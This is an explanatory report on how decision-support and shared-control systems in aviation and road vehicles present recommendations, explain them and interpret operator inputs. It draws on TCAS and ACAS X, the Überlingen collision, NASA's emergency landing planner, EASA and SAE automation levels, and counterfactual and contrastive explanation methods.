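# How decision-support systems explain candidate actions and interpret operator inputs in shared control

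## Decision support, shared control and takeover

Decision support and shared control are two ways of dividing work between a person and a computer. A decision-support system computes possible actions, such as airports where an aircraft could divert, and leaves the choice to the person using or supervising it (the operator). In shared control, the person and the automation act on the same task at the same time, as when a driver and a steering assistant both turn one wheel. A takeover is the moment when control passes from one to the other. Pilots, drivers, air traffic controllers and clinicians all use these systems. In every case, the operator needs to know what the system proposes and why, and the system needs a way to infer what the operator wants.

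In a hypothetical flight, an airliner loses part of its hydraulics an hour from its destination. An onboard assistant compares the airports within reach, proposes Airport A and shows the route on the screen. The pilot looks at the proposal, says nothing and begins a turn toward Airport B, which is closer.

Suppose the assistant has correctly worked out that the fault has weakened the brakes, so the aircraft now needs a long runway, and only airport A has one. The pilot may not have made that connection, because the screen showed the airport's name and a route but no reason for choosing it. The channel from system to operator carries both candidate actions, such as landing at A, and the reasons for them.

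The system must also interpret the operator's inputs, and here the only input is the turn. The pilot may have rejected A, but may also be avoiding a storm on the way there, following a controller's instruction, making time for a checklist, or turning because of a misread screen. In the first few seconds, the heading change looks the same in all these cases, but the pilot needs different help in each. A pilot who has misread the screen needs a correction, while one who is avoiding a storm needs a new route to A.

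### Advice, shared control and traded control

The diversion assistant only advises. The pilot decides and the pilot flies, and ignoring the advice meets no resistance.

In shared control, the driver and the system steer at the same time. Some cars on sale, for example, have a lane-keeping assistant that applies a light torque to the steering wheel while the driver's hands stay on it. The driver feels the torque and can yield to it or push back, and their combined effort determines the wheel's position. In traded control, the driver and the system take turns. A traffic-jam system, for example, drives the car by itself on a congested motorway and signals the driver to take the wheel before the motorway ends. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank distinguished shared from traded control in 1978, and researchers still dispute which suits cars better.

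The term "shared control" is more useful when limited to cases where the operator's and the machine's commands have to be combined, though people often apply it to any machine that needs human help. The narrow sense excludes warnings and advice, where only the operator acts. It also excludes the computer that keeps an aerodynamically unstable fighter in the air. The pilot and computer are both active, but they have no task in common because the computer is doing a job that no pilot could do alone.

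One vehicle can combine shared and traded control. A driver who has torque guidance on the wheel and adaptive cruise control (which keeps a safe distance from the car ahead) shares control of the steering and trades control of the speed. The driver's inputs therefore need to be interpreted differently. A small push on the wheel contributes to a joint movement, while a press on the brake normally returns control of the speed to the driver.

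### Levels of automation

Engineers also grade systems by how much the machine does unaided, on a scale from suggesting an action to carrying it out. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published an influential version in 2000, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) builds on it in its March 2024 guidance on machine learning in aviation. In EASA's summary, designers can automate four functions that match stages of human information processing: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing among alternatives, and carrying out the choice. The level of automation can differ between functions. The diversion assistant, for example, does most of the analysis but does not fly the aircraft.

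SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the usual reference for road vehicles, defines six levels of automation. At Level 0 the driver does all the driving. A Level 1 feature controls either steering or speed and a Level 2 feature controls both, but at both levels the driver still watches the road and corrects the system. At Level 3 the system does all the driving while it is on, and the person in the driver's seat must respond to a request to intervene or an obvious vehicle failure. A Level 4 system handles its own failures, stopping safely if necessary, but works only under set conditions, such as within a mapped district, while a Level 5 system has no such limits.

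At Level 3, unlike Level 2, the person no longer has to monitor the driving. SAE International compares the Level 3 user to somebody who notices a fire alarm without having been watching it. The takeover alert then has to provide most of the information, since the person may have none.

SAE levels apply to the feature in use rather than to the car, so one car can operate at Level 2 on one road and Level 3 on the next. They also describe the role that the design gives the person, regardless of what the person does, so a driver who neglects the road while cruise control is on is still the driver. Warnings and automatic emergency braking fall outside the scale because neither takes over any part of driving on a sustained basis, and the scale therefore has no level for systems that only give advice.

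EASA's scale does have one. Its levels turn on authority, which the agency defines as being able to decide without the other party's approval. The levels that matter most for the exchange between operator and system are these:

| EASA level | What the system does | Operator's authority | EASA's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, assistance | Supports a decision that the operator makes | Full | A suggested radio frequency, which the pilot accepts or amends; an optimised diversion option |
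| 2A, cooperation | Acts automatically, and may decide, under the operator's direction | Full | Continuing an automatic landing or going around; configuring the aircraft for approach |
| 2B, collaboration | Decides and acts under supervision, and can change who does what | Partial | A virtual co-pilot in an airliner with a reduced crew |

(To go around is to abandon the landing and climb away. At Level 2A the pilot can still do so after the system has decided to land.)

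At Level 2A the designers fix the division of work in advance, and at 2B it can change during the flight. In one of EASA's illustrations of 2B, the system manages speed during a descent while the pilot manages attitude and trim and does not touch the throttles. EASA also requires that each task belong to either the pilot or the system at any moment, never to both. Under that rule, its "collaboration" is closer to control traded task by task and is not shared control in the narrow sense, although the pilot and system pursue the same goal.

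The boundaries between levels are not sharp, as a use case that EASA worked through with Boeing shows. An auto-taxi system receives a clearance from the ground controller, plans a route, asks the pilot to approve it and then drives the aircraft along the taxiways. The pilot can override the system at any point except when it reads the clearance back to the controller, which it does without separate approval from the pilot. This gives the system some authority, which is a mark of 2B, and the readback is more than a formality because it informs a third party of what the aircraft is about to do. The use case nevertheless classifies the system as 2A, the closest match overall, on the grounds that one or two traits of a higher level should not decide the matter. This is hard to reconcile with guidance elsewhere in the same document that applicants should take the highest level that applies to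 a system and assume the higher one when in doubt.

EASA is still expanding the scheme. A draft released for comment in June (EASA, 2026) extends the guidance to Level 3, where the operator may be remote or absent. A paper for a September conference of aviation authorities (EASA, 2026) also lists a Level 0, for systems that process information but have no direct contact with an end user and no link to decisions.

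### The second operator

Much of the difficulty in these systems arises when a second operator has to review, join or take over a task that the automation or another person has already been doing.

A pilot working with an automated co-pilot may need to take back a task partway through. When EASA wrote its 2024 guidance, it found no compelling Level 2 example outside research, so it invented a virtual co-pilot named Proxima. In the scenario, a single pilot is descending toward Frankfurt when the autopilot fails. The pilot flies by hand, and Proxima can take on the navigation, the radio and the management of the failure. A pilot who then wants the radio back has to join an exchange with air traffic control that Proxima has been conducting. Human crews partly avoid this problem because their procedures often require one person to check another's decision before it takes effect. EASA points out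 that this check keeps the second person aware of the sequence of actions, as well as catching errors. An automated co-pilot has to keep the pilot aware in some other way.

A driver who is asked to take over is in a harder position. In an example from SAE International, a Level 3 system driving in congested traffic reaches a serious crash where emergency crews are directing cars to the exit. The system issues a request to intervene, and the person in the driver's seat must promptly take over, perhaps without having followed the road for some time.

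The third kind of second operator works from outside the vehicle. For example, when a driverless car stops for an object that appears too large to drive over, a remote assistant might look through its cameras, see that the object is an empty bag and instruct the car to proceed. SAE International distinguishes remote assistants, who supply information or advice while the car does all the driving, from remote drivers, who steer or brake from a distance. The three kinds of operator lack different information when they step in. The pilot has been present throughout but busy, the driver can see the whole scene but knows little of what led up to it, and the assistant depends on what the car transmits.

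### Explanation, transparency, situation awareness and mode

An explanation is information about why a system recommends or takes an action, given to someone who must judge or use it. EASA distinguishes this from explainability, the system's capability to provide such information. It also distinguishes the needs of engineers and accident investigators, who may want a model's inner workings, from those of a pilot or controller in the middle of a job. EASA calls meeting the needs of pilots and controllers operational explainability and has drafted design objectives for it.

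Transparency is broader than explainability. It is how far the operator can see what the system is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen next. A map of the route an autopilot will fly adds transparency even though it gives no reason for the route. In its conference paper, EASA treats transparency and explainability as one theme and includes the system's limitations and assumptions among the things people need to understand.

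Situation awareness is a property of the person. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley described it in 1995 as perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, understanding what they mean and anticipating how things will develop. On the hypothetical flight, the pilot has to notice the hydraulic warning, understand that braking will be weak, and foresee that the aircraft may run off the end of B's runway. A pilot can do the first two without doing the third. EASA calls the machine's counterpart "situation representation", expressly to avoid personifying the software. Automation can reduce or improve a person's awareness. People who only supervise tend to monitor less of what is going on, but in some driving experiments automation improved awareness among drivers with a reason to stay attentive, probably because it freed them from the manual work.

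A mode is the function that the automation is currently performing, such as holding a heading or following a programmed route. A mode error is an action that would be right in another mode but is wrong in the current one. Such errors are more likely when a system has many modes and when it can switch between them without a command from the operator. A mode error led to the 2013 accident of the New York ferry *Seastreak Wall Street*, whose captain did not realise that the propulsion controls were in a backup mode. EASA's levels do not help prevent mode errors, because the operator needs to know what the system is doing now, and the agency assigns each system one permanent level based on the most it can do.

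### How a correct calculation can still fail

On the diversion flight the assistant's ranking of airports is correct, and the flight can still end badly through either channel.

When the system shows only "A", a pilot who sees that B is closer cannot tell whether the recommendation is sound. Adding the reason may not be enough if it comes in the wrong form. EASA warns that people under stress and high workload can fix on one solution and become unable to consider others, and that a long explanation loses its value when the operator cannot absorb it. A paragraph about braking coefficients would be accurate but nearly useless at that moment. EASA's conference paper is right that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, because this pilot is in the loop with full authority and is still about to land on a runway that is too short.

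Suppose the pilot understands why the assistant recommends airport A, but a passenger has collapsed. The cabin crew reported this by intercom, and nobody entered it into the assistant. The pilot judges that reaching the closer airport, B, is worth a harder landing and turns toward it. The assistant's recommendation is still correct given its data, but the pilot is now solving a different problem. EASA describes this kind of mismatch, in which the operator addresses something missing from the system's representation of the situation and the response then looks out of context. An assistant designed to treat every departure from its advice as a mistake would repeat its warning to a pilot who has already taken it into account.

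Speech reduces the ambiguity but does not remove it. EASA distinguishes misunderstanding, where the listener fails to recover the literal meaning of a message, from misinterpretation, where the listener fills in what was left unsaid in a way the speaker did not intend. If the pilot says "take us to the nearest one", then even if the system recognizes every word correctly, the pilot could mean the nearest airport or the nearest one with a long enough runway.

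The consequences of a misreading depend on how the pilot and the system divide control. A system that only advises wastes the pilot's time with a bad suggestion. One that shares the controls may push against a turn the pilot has good reason to make. In traded control, the automation may keep flying after the pilot thinks it has disengaged, or disengage without the pilot realizing.

If there is enough time, explanations and operator inputs can each help correct misunderstandings in the other. Suppose an assistant recommends Airport A, but the pilot turns toward Airport B. The assistant could respond by showing that B's runway is too short given the current state of the brakes. A pilot who had missed this would learn it, and a pilot with a sick passenger could say so and ask for the best way to land at B. Showing the name of Airport A again in larger letters would help neither pilot.

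## How candidate actions are chosen and displayed

The assistant on the diversion flight displayed one airport and a route to it. It could have used the same calculation to produce an order to turn, a ranked list of airports, a map with the unusable runways greyed out, or a comment on the pilot's choice of B. It could also have loaded the route to A and waited for approval. The main difference between these displays is how much has already been decided when the operator looks, because that limits how the operator can usefully respond.

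### A single command

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which large passenger and cargo aircraft must carry, gives pilots one instruction, which they must start following within a few seconds. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes how TCAS chooses that instruction. It interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and works out their distance, bearing and altitude from the replies. It then extends both flight paths in straight lines to estimate when the aircraft will be closest and how far apart they will be. If both values are small, the software models a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming the pilot takes five seconds to react. It picks the direction that gives more separation, and then the lowest vertical rate that provides enough separation.

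The pilots usually hear "Traffic, traffic" first, while a display highlights the other aircraft. If the threat remains, they hear a resolution advisory such as "Climb, climb", and the vertical speed indicator marks the rates to avoid in red and the rates to fly in green. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units exchange messages so that one crew climbs and the other descends. The pilots can comply or not, but they cannot query the instruction, and they would have no time to with a collision perhaps half a minute away.

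A command given without an explanation can easily fail when another command contradicts it. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 freighter were flying at the same altitude on crossing paths near Überlingen in southern Germany. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigation bureau (BFU), reconstructs the last minute. The controller in Zurich noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev crew to descend quickly. Seven seconds after the controller began speaking, just as the Tupolev's pilot pushed the control column forward, the onboard collision-avoidance system (TCAS) issued a climb command to the Tupolev and a descend command to the Boeing. A copilot with no assigned duties on the Tupolev's flight pointed out the climb command, but the captain answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller repeated the instruction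 and the Tupolev kept descending, while the Boeing's crew followed TCAS and descended too. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the TCAS commands, killing all 71 people on board.

The controller did not know that TCAS had issued commands. The Boeing's crew reported their descent 13 seconds before the collision, but the controller, who was working two radar positions alone, did not hear it. The Tupolev's crew heard only their own command. A climb command to one TCAS aircraft implies a descend command to the other, but the crew had to know that from training. Their manual was muddled, because it prohibited manoeuvres against an advisory but also described air traffic control as the basic system for avoiding collisions. BFU concluded that the crew would probably have obeyed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first. TCAS could have prevented the collision by switching the Boeing to a climb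 once the Tupolev failed to comply, but its logic did not allow that reversal until engineers later changed it.

Pilots often fail to follow TCAS advisories, usually without harm. *What's Going On Up There?* (Drozdowski and Michalski) used radar data from nine million flight hours in Europe and classified only 38% of advisories as followed. In 58% of cases, pilots flew the opposite way or did not follow the advisory. Compliance was markedly better 12 seconds after the advisory, but pilots were still flying almost a third incorrectly. According to FlightGlobal, about half of the pilots given a TCAS command to climb or descend did not reach the required vertical rate, even with a generous margin. The US Federal Aviation Administration has given higher compliance figures, which The Air Current reports as 65% for climbs and 70% for descents. The criteria may differ, but even these rates are low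 for a last defence against collision. Some crews receive no commands at all, as *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) found aircraft flying daily with TCAS out of service or in a mode that gives only traffic alerts.

Needless alerts are a plausible part of the explanation. More than 80% of TCAS alerts concern aircraft that are intentionally and safely separated, as Rosenkrans (2014), in *ACAS X*, reports. The successor system, ACAS X, aims to reduce them by replacing the hand-written rules with a table of costs that engineers compute in advance. Each entry gives the expected cost of an advisory in a particular state, meaning a combination of the aircraft's relative positions, speeds and so on:

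$$Q(s,a) = c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\min_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here $s$ is the state, $a$ is an advisory (or no advisory), and $c$ is its immediate cost. $P$ is the probability of reaching each possible next state $s'$, and the last term is the cost of acting as well as possible from $s'$ onward. The computation starts at the moment of a potential collision, when the costs are known, and works backwards. Kochenderfer and colleagues put the number of states at up to 10 million and the computing time at about ten minutes on a desktop machine.

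Because sensors leave some doubt about the true state in flight, ACAS X estimates a probability for each state every second, weights the table's costs by these probabilities, and issues the advisory with the lowest average cost. In an example from Rosenkrans, staying silent has a cost of 0.8 and "level off" has a cost of 0.1, so the pilot hears "level off". Engineers set how cautious the system is by adjusting the relative costs. Ignoring smaller costs, if a near collision has a cost of 1 and an alert has a cost of 0.01, an alert is worth issuing when it cuts the chance of a near collision by more than one percentage point.

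Some of the resulting advice is surprising. When another aircraft is at almost the same altitude, the best-scoring option can be to wait a moment and see which of the two ends up higher. An aircraft climbing from just below another may need to keep climbing through the other's altitude because there is no longer time to level off and pass beneath it. Pilots do not see this reasoning. The developers kept the TCAS displays and voice commands so that crews would not need to learn new ones.

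In early simulations, ACAS X cut the risk of a near collision to 4.8% of the risk with no system, compared with 9.0% for TCAS, and issued 40% fewer alerts. But it issued over a third more alerts than TCAS on approaches to closely spaced parallel runways, which its developers had not modelled. The Air Current gives more recent figures of 65% fewer nuisance alerts and a 20% lower risk of collision than with TCAS. European rules have accepted the airliner version, ACAS Xa, as an alternative to TCAS since March 2025, according to Aviacionline's *EU Updates Air Transport Regulations to Allow Advanced Collision Avoidance Systems*. In the United States, a bill summarised by the House Transportation Committee (2026) would require it on aircraft that must now carry TCAS.

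An airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025 at about 300 feet. The airliner's collision-avoidance system withholds climb and descend commands below 1,000 feet, so the crew got only a traffic alert, 19 seconds before impact. ACAS Xa has the same limit and would not have given them a command either. US investigators calculated that ACAS X aboard the helicopter would have alerted its pilots 73 seconds before impact. This is a good argument for giving operators plain information earlier when a command is impossible. Funk (2026), in *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate*, reports an agreement to require cockpit displays of nearby traffic in civilian aircraft, although the bill had yet to pass in mid-November.

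### A ranked list

A crew that has to divert usually has minutes to decide, which is enough time to compare several options. *The Emergency Landing Planner Experiment* (Meuleau, Neukom and colleagues) describes a NASA system that ranks runways for a damaged airliner. The planner scatters 1,000 points through the surrounding airspace, links each to its 100 nearest neighbours and assigns every link a risk based on the weather, the aircraft's remaining ability to manoeuvre and the danger to people below. A search algorithm then looks for the safest path to each runway, taking account of the runway's length, wind, visibility and emergency services. The calculation takes under six seconds, so the planner can repeat it as the aircraft moves or if something else breaks.

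The pilots read the result on the small text screen they already use for route planning. It lists up to five options per page, from lowest risk to highest, each with the runway's length, distance and direction. Two-letter codes give the main risks, such as RL for runway length and CE for a low cloud ceiling. Pressing a button beside an option draws its route on the navigation display as a dashed line, and another key makes that route active. The crew can also look up an airport's weather, edit the route or page down to lower-ranked options.

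NASA tested the planner in 2010 with five crews of professional airline pilots in a full-motion simulator. Each crew flew 16 runs with a damaged wing or tail, in mild or severe weather. On some runs they had the planner, and on others they had either a plain list of nearby airports grouped by runway length or a ranking without routes that ignored weather along the way. In mild weather the planner made no measurable difference, because a big airport nearby was usually the best choice and the pilots found it anyway. In severe weather they had to check one airport after another. In a few of the hardest cases they took more than 20 minutes to decide with the plain list, but four to five minutes with the planner. The pilots liked having the planner in all conditions.

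Several crews chose a 13,000-foot runway at Colorado Springs that the risk model had ranked low because visibility there was one mile in blowing snow, with a strong crosswind. Almost all of them lost control. The top-ranked runway was only 7,000 feet long but had good visibility and a strong headwind, and the crews that chose it generally landed safely. The display may have contributed to the poor choices. It could list the main risks of an option but not show how severe they were, because the screen had no colour and little space. A pilot comparing two lines of text would see the difference in runway length immediately but would have to open another page to find the snow.

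On two other points, Meuleau and colleagues accepted that the pilots had exposed faults in the planner's models. The pilots wanted gentler turns and a longer straight approach than the planner offered, especially when the aircraft was hard to control, and they avoided rough terrain near the runway, which the risk model ignored. The researchers also acknowledged that five crews are too few for firm statistics, and that the pilots grew tired and came to know the scenarios.

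A later aid from the Georgia Institute of Technology, described by Watts, Christmann and colleagues in *Development and Evaluation of an Automated Path Planning Aid*, added a dial that let pilots re-sort the landing sites to suit the kind of emergency. Pilots chose better sites in most of the cases tested. They took longer on average, but were faster in emergencies they had not met before. On the hypothetical diversion flight, the pilot with the sick passenger could use a dial like this to ask for the shortest flying time, which would also give the assistant some information about the passenger without anyone typing it in.

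### A map of safe and unsafe actions

A ranking reduces many considerations to a single order, and the operator sees only the options that the designers thought to include. In ecological interface design, which Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen set out in 1992, the display instead shows the limits that the situation places on any action, and the operator finds an action within them.

Researchers at Delft University of Technology applied the idea to air traffic control in the solution space diagram. When a controller selects an aircraft, a ring appears around it. Each point in the ring stands for a velocity the aircraft could fly, with the direction from the centre showing the heading and the distance from the centre showing the speed. Shaded wedges cover the velocities that would bring the aircraft too close to another aircraft.

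The geometry is simple. Suppose the other aircraft is at distance $d$ and the required separation is $R$. If both fly straight, they will come too close when the selected aircraft's velocity relative to the other points within an angle

$$\theta = \arcsin(R/d)$$

of the line between them. With a separation of 5 nautical miles, the angle is about 14 degrees at a distance of 20 miles and 30 degrees at 10 miles. Adding the other aircraft's own velocity moves this cone to the right place on the ring. Nearby aircraft therefore cast wide wedges, and the controller can see the room for manoeuvre shrinking as a conflict gets closer. The controller can choose any point in the clear part of the ring and send the corresponding heading and speed to the pilot.

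The diagram shows why an action is unsafe, since each wedge belongs to a particular aircraft, but it doesn't show which safe action is best. In dense traffic the wedges overlap and make the diagram hard to read. The calculation is wrong if an aircraft turns or its reported position is inaccurate.

In an experiment that Clark Borst and colleagues published in 2017, sixteen participants supervised an automated adviser for air traffic control that sometimes relied on faulty position data. A version of the diagram that linked each wedge explicitly to its aircraft helped them detect and diagnose the fault in complex traffic. It also made them more inclined to take over from the automation, whether or not anything was wrong. A person who can see a dozen acceptable solutions has less reason to accept the one the machine proposes. Rejecting the machine's solution does little harm if the person's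 own is as good, but it defeats the purpose of automation meant to save the person work.

### A critique of the operator's plan

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller proposes that decision aids stop leading with a recommendation. In what he calls evaluative AI, the operator names a possible decision, the system gives the evidence for and against it, and the operator can then ask about another. Miller argues that recommendations encourage people to accept or dismiss an answer without working through the problem, and that adding an explanation does not change this. He does not test evaluative AI in the paper.

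On the diversion flight, the pilot would enter B, see that it is close but has a short runway, and weigh both facts against the passenger's condition. The scheme's weakness is that the pilot has to think of the airports to enter. A pilot who has fixed on B may never enter another, and a system that only checks finished plans leaves the most laborious work to the pilot, who has the least time.

For a 2023 paper, Zelun Tony Zhang and colleagues interviewed professional pilots about two rough prototypes. One ranked airports by criteria the pilot set, and the other highlighted facts the pilot should know but made no recommendations. The pilots did not expect to trust either prototype blindly, but they did not want the system to manage their trust while they were making a decision. They wanted to be able to direct the system and to have its help throughout the flight.

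In *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), Zhang and colleagues compared the two kinds of help, recommendations and what they call continuous support, with 32 professional pilots handling diversions. A pilot who receives a recommendation tends to reason backwards from the proposed airport, looking for reasons to accept or reject it. Continuous support let pilots reason forwards from the conditions to a choice, and they thought more about matters outside the system's data. Adding recommendations to continuous support made their decisions faster but could interrupt the forward reasoning. This suggests that timing matters as much as the form of the display. An assistant that had pointed out the short runway at B before the hydraulics failed, or right after, would have had less need to object once the pilot was turning.

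### A proposal awaiting consent

A system that can carry out an action itself may prepare it and ask the operator for permission. Cars are starting to do this with lane changes. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers driver control assistance systems, which steer and control speed while the driver supervises (SAE Level 2). It distinguishes driver-initiated, driver-confirmed and system-initiated manoeuvres.

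When a car computes that it should move left to pass a truck, its design determines what happens if the driver does nothing. In a driver-confirmed manoeuvre, the car proposes the lane change and stays in its lane until the driver confirms. In a system-initiated manoeuvre, it changes lane unless the driver intervenes. The driver's silence is therefore treated as refusal in the first case and consent in the second, regardless of how attentive the driver is.

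The driver remains legally responsible in all three cases, but the demands on the system differ. When the system initiates a manoeuvre, it must be designed to aim at following national traffic rules. When the driver initiates one, the system only helps to carry it out and does not ensure that it is legal. Because traffic rules vary so much between countries, the regulation accepts that system-initiated and driver-confirmed manoeuvres may not fully comply with them, and relies on the driver's involvement to compensate. A driver who confirms a lane change is therefore also expected to check it.

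Pressing a button to confirm a proposal is weak evidence that the driver checked it. The regulation requires these cars to monitor whether the driver's hands are on the wheel or eyes are on the road, but according to the regulation, current monitoring cannot directly detect whether the driver's mind is elsewhere. A driver who has confirmed fifty good proposals has little reason to check the next one carefully. General evidence on this kind of overreliance comes later in the report.

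It can also be unclear how much the driver has agreed to. The regulation allows a series of manoeuvres to count as one if they follow each other closely and serve a single goal, such as changing lanes and then negotiating an intersection. If one confirmation covers the series, the driver approves the turn before they can see the traffic at the intersection. For a lane change, the regulation's sequence at least gives an attentive driver some warning. The indicator comes on before the car moves sideways, and the manoeuvre itself starts only when a front tyre crosses the lane marking. Braking, steering, accelerating or using the transmission counts as an override.

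### Advice that resembles the operator's own solution

The system must select which of several workable actions to recommend, however it displays them. Carl Westin, Clark Borst and Brian Hilburn suspected that controllers reject sound advice partly because they would have solved the problem differently. They used the term "strategic conformance" for the match between the machine's approach and the individual controller's, and devised a way to test their hypothesis.

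Sixteen professional air traffic controllers resolved traffic conflicts in a simulator while the researchers recorded their solutions. Later they saw the same conflicts again, with the airspace rotated and the names changed so that they would not recognise them. This time, what appeared to be an automated adviser proposed a solution on a solution space diagram, either the controller's own earlier solution or a different but workable one from a colleague. The controllers accepted their own solutions more often, agreed with them more strongly and responded to them faster, but still rejected roughly a quarter of them. Either controllers do not always solve the same problem the same way, or some of them distrust advice because they think a machine produced it. Both would limit what personalised advice can achieve.

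MAHALO, a European research project that ran from 2020 to 2022, replaced the recordings with machine learning. The researchers trained one model on each controller's decisions and another on the group's, and compared their advice with that of a model that optimised the solution without copying anyone. They also varied how much the display showed, from the proposed heading alone to a solution space diagram with a written explanation. In simulations with Italian and Swedish controllers, neither personalised advice nor a more transparent display reliably gained more acceptance.

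Acceptance alone is a poor target. An adviser that had learned from the crews in NASA's simulator might well have recommended the long runway at Colorado Springs, and the crews would have happily accepted. Conformance is more useful for choosing between actions that are about equally safe, such as passing another aircraft on the left or right, because following the controller's habit then has no downside.

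### The German trials of a digital controller

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) recently finished LOKI, a four-year project on collaboration between people and AI in aviation. Its digital controller, DIRC, displays candidate actions and can also take on some air traffic control tasks itself. DIRC and the human controller can change how they divide the work as they go. *Design and positioning of an HMI for cooperative working* (Böhm, Meier and colleagues) places this in the context of single-controller operation, in which one person works with a digital partner.

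In simulations, the human and digital controllers together handled up to 25% more traffic than the current maximum for a sector, the main result published in DLR's *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit* (2026). The announcement does not give the number of controllers, how often they corrected DIRC, or how many conflicts they missed. It also introduces IPAS, a pilot assistant that helps crews choose alternative routes and airports. The researchers studied what information pilots need to judge its recommendations, but the announcement includes no decision times or error rates to compare with NASA's.

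The 25% measures what the pair can do while both are working. It doesn't show whether the human would notice a bad instruction from DIRC while watching more aircraft with less time for each. It also means that if DIRC failed at peak load, one person would suddenly be responsible for more traffic than the sector's current limit allows.

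## How the reasons for a recommendation are produced

Choosing the best airport and explaining the choice are separate computations. Suppose the assistant on the diversion flight scores airports by adding up penalties, so that zero is ideal and lower is worse. These invented scores lead it to recommend A:

| | Airport A | Airport B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying time | -2.0 | -1.0 | -1.0 |
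| Runway | -1.5 | -3.5 | +2.0 |
| Weather | -0.5 | -0.5 | 0 |
| Total | -4.0 | -5.0 | +1.0 |

A pilot could ask why A ranks above B, what would put B ahead, or which facts they have missed. Each question needs its own calculation, but all three calculations start from this table.

### Why A and not B

People who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind, even if they don't mention it. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, calls what happened the fact and the imagined alternative the foil. Miller builds on the philosopher Peter Lipton's condition that explaining why P happened rather than Q requires naming a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. Leaving out what the two cases share keeps the answer short.

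Applied to the table, the condition leaves only the criteria on which the airports' scores differ:

$$\{c : s_c(A) \neq s_c(B)\} = \{\text{time},\ \text{runway}\}$$

Here $s_c$ is an airport's score on criterion $c$. Weather lowers both totals by 0.5, so it does not explain the choice. A scores higher because its runway advantage (+2.0) outweighs its time penalty (-1.0). The screen could show "A takes longer to reach, but B's runway leaves little margin with weak brakes".

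The answer depends on the foil, which is the alternative the pilot compares the recommendation with. A pilot who wonders why the assistant doesn't recommend continuing to the destination needs a comparison between continuing and the recommended action. If a pilot asks why the assistant recommends A now when it recommended B ten minutes ago, the foil is a recommendation the assistant actually made, and the explanation is whatever changed in between.

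Sometimes the system has not worked out a plan for the foil, the alternative the user asks about. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) treats the user's question as an added constraint on the planning problem. If the user asks "Why not B?", the system finds the best plan that ends at B and compares it with the original. The comparison can also reveal planner errors. Adding a constraint cannot improve on an optimal plan, so if the constrained plan scores higher, the original was not optimal.

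### Splitting a score into its parts

The table is easy to explain because it keeps time, runway and weather separate, which many learned systems do not. In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. It usually produces a single number $Q(s,a)$ for each action, as in ACAS X's table, but the number measures expected reward instead of cost. That number alone does not show whether the runway or the weather determined the recommendation.

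Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, keep the types of reward separate during training:

$$R(s,a)=\sum_c R_c(s,a), \qquad Q(s,a)=\sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

They then define a reward difference explanation, which compares two actions one type at a time:

$$\Delta_c(s,a_1,a_2)=Q_c(s,a_1)-Q_c(s,a_2)$$

For the diversion, this is the last column of the table. With a dozen criteria, the column would be too long to read in a hurry, so they also define a minimal sufficient explanation, which is the smallest set of advantages that outweighs the recommended action's total disadvantages (here 1.0, for time). The runway advantage is enough by itself. If A also had slightly better emergency services, the explanation would leave them out.

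The definition also determines which disadvantages to mention. The system subtracts the smallest selected advantage from the total of all selected advantages, then finds the smallest set of disadvantages that exceeds the remainder. These disadvantages show why the explanation needs every advantage it lists. If the runway is the only advantage selected, the remainder is zero and the time penalty exceeds it, so the pilot would see both the runway and the time.

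Separate scores can mislead if the system learns them in the wrong way. Juozapaitis and colleagues used an earlier method to train an agent in a small grid game, and the agent got stuck directly below a treasure chest, walking into a wall until the game ended. The separate scores showed that the method had learned each type of reward as if the agent would go on to do whatever was best for that type, so the total included gold that the agent never collected. Their own method first finds the next action with the highest total score, then updates every score using that same action. They prove that each score converges to its correct value when the scores are stored in a table.

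The diversion assistant could make a similar mistake by scoring time on the direct route to A but weather on a detour around the storm. Both scores might be accurate, but no single flight would achieve both.

### What would change the answer

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have led to a different result. In the form given by *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), the system returned $p$ because certain variables had the values they did, and with other values for those variables and everything else unchanged, it would have returned $p'$. The paper finds such a change by solving

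$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

where $x$ is the actual input, $x'$ the altered one, $f$ the system's output and $y'$ the output wanted. The first term pulls the output toward $y'$, and the distance $d$ keeps the change small. In practice, the software raises $\lambda$ step by step until the output is close enough.

For the diversion, let $f$ be A's lead over B and let the target be zero, a tie. If the runway score has weight $w$, currently 1, the lead is

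$$f(w)=-1.0+2.0\,w$$

which is zero at $w=0.5$. Halving the runway weight gives both airports a total of -3.25, and with any lower weight B wins. This tells the pilot how far their priorities would have to differ from the designers' before the recommendation changed.

Other counterfactuals concern facts the pilot can check. B would also rank first if A's time score fell below -3.0, perhaps because of a strong headwind, or if B's runway score rose above -2.5. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* recommends offering several varied counterfactuals because any one may describe a change that is no use to the reader.

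Much depends on how the system measures distance. The paper suggests adding up the changes in all the variables after dividing each by how much that variable typically varies:

$$d(x,x')=\sum_k \frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

MAD is the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that a few extreme values barely affect. With this distance, a ten-knot change in wind counts as small, and the method tends to change few variables at once. It can still find changes that are small but impossible. For example, better brakes would improve the runway scores of both airports, so a counterfactual in which they help only at B is meaningless. A counterfactual also covers only some of the relevant factors. None of the counterfactuals above includes the weather, but a thunderstorm over A could still reverse the ranking.

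### Where the pilot's picture differs

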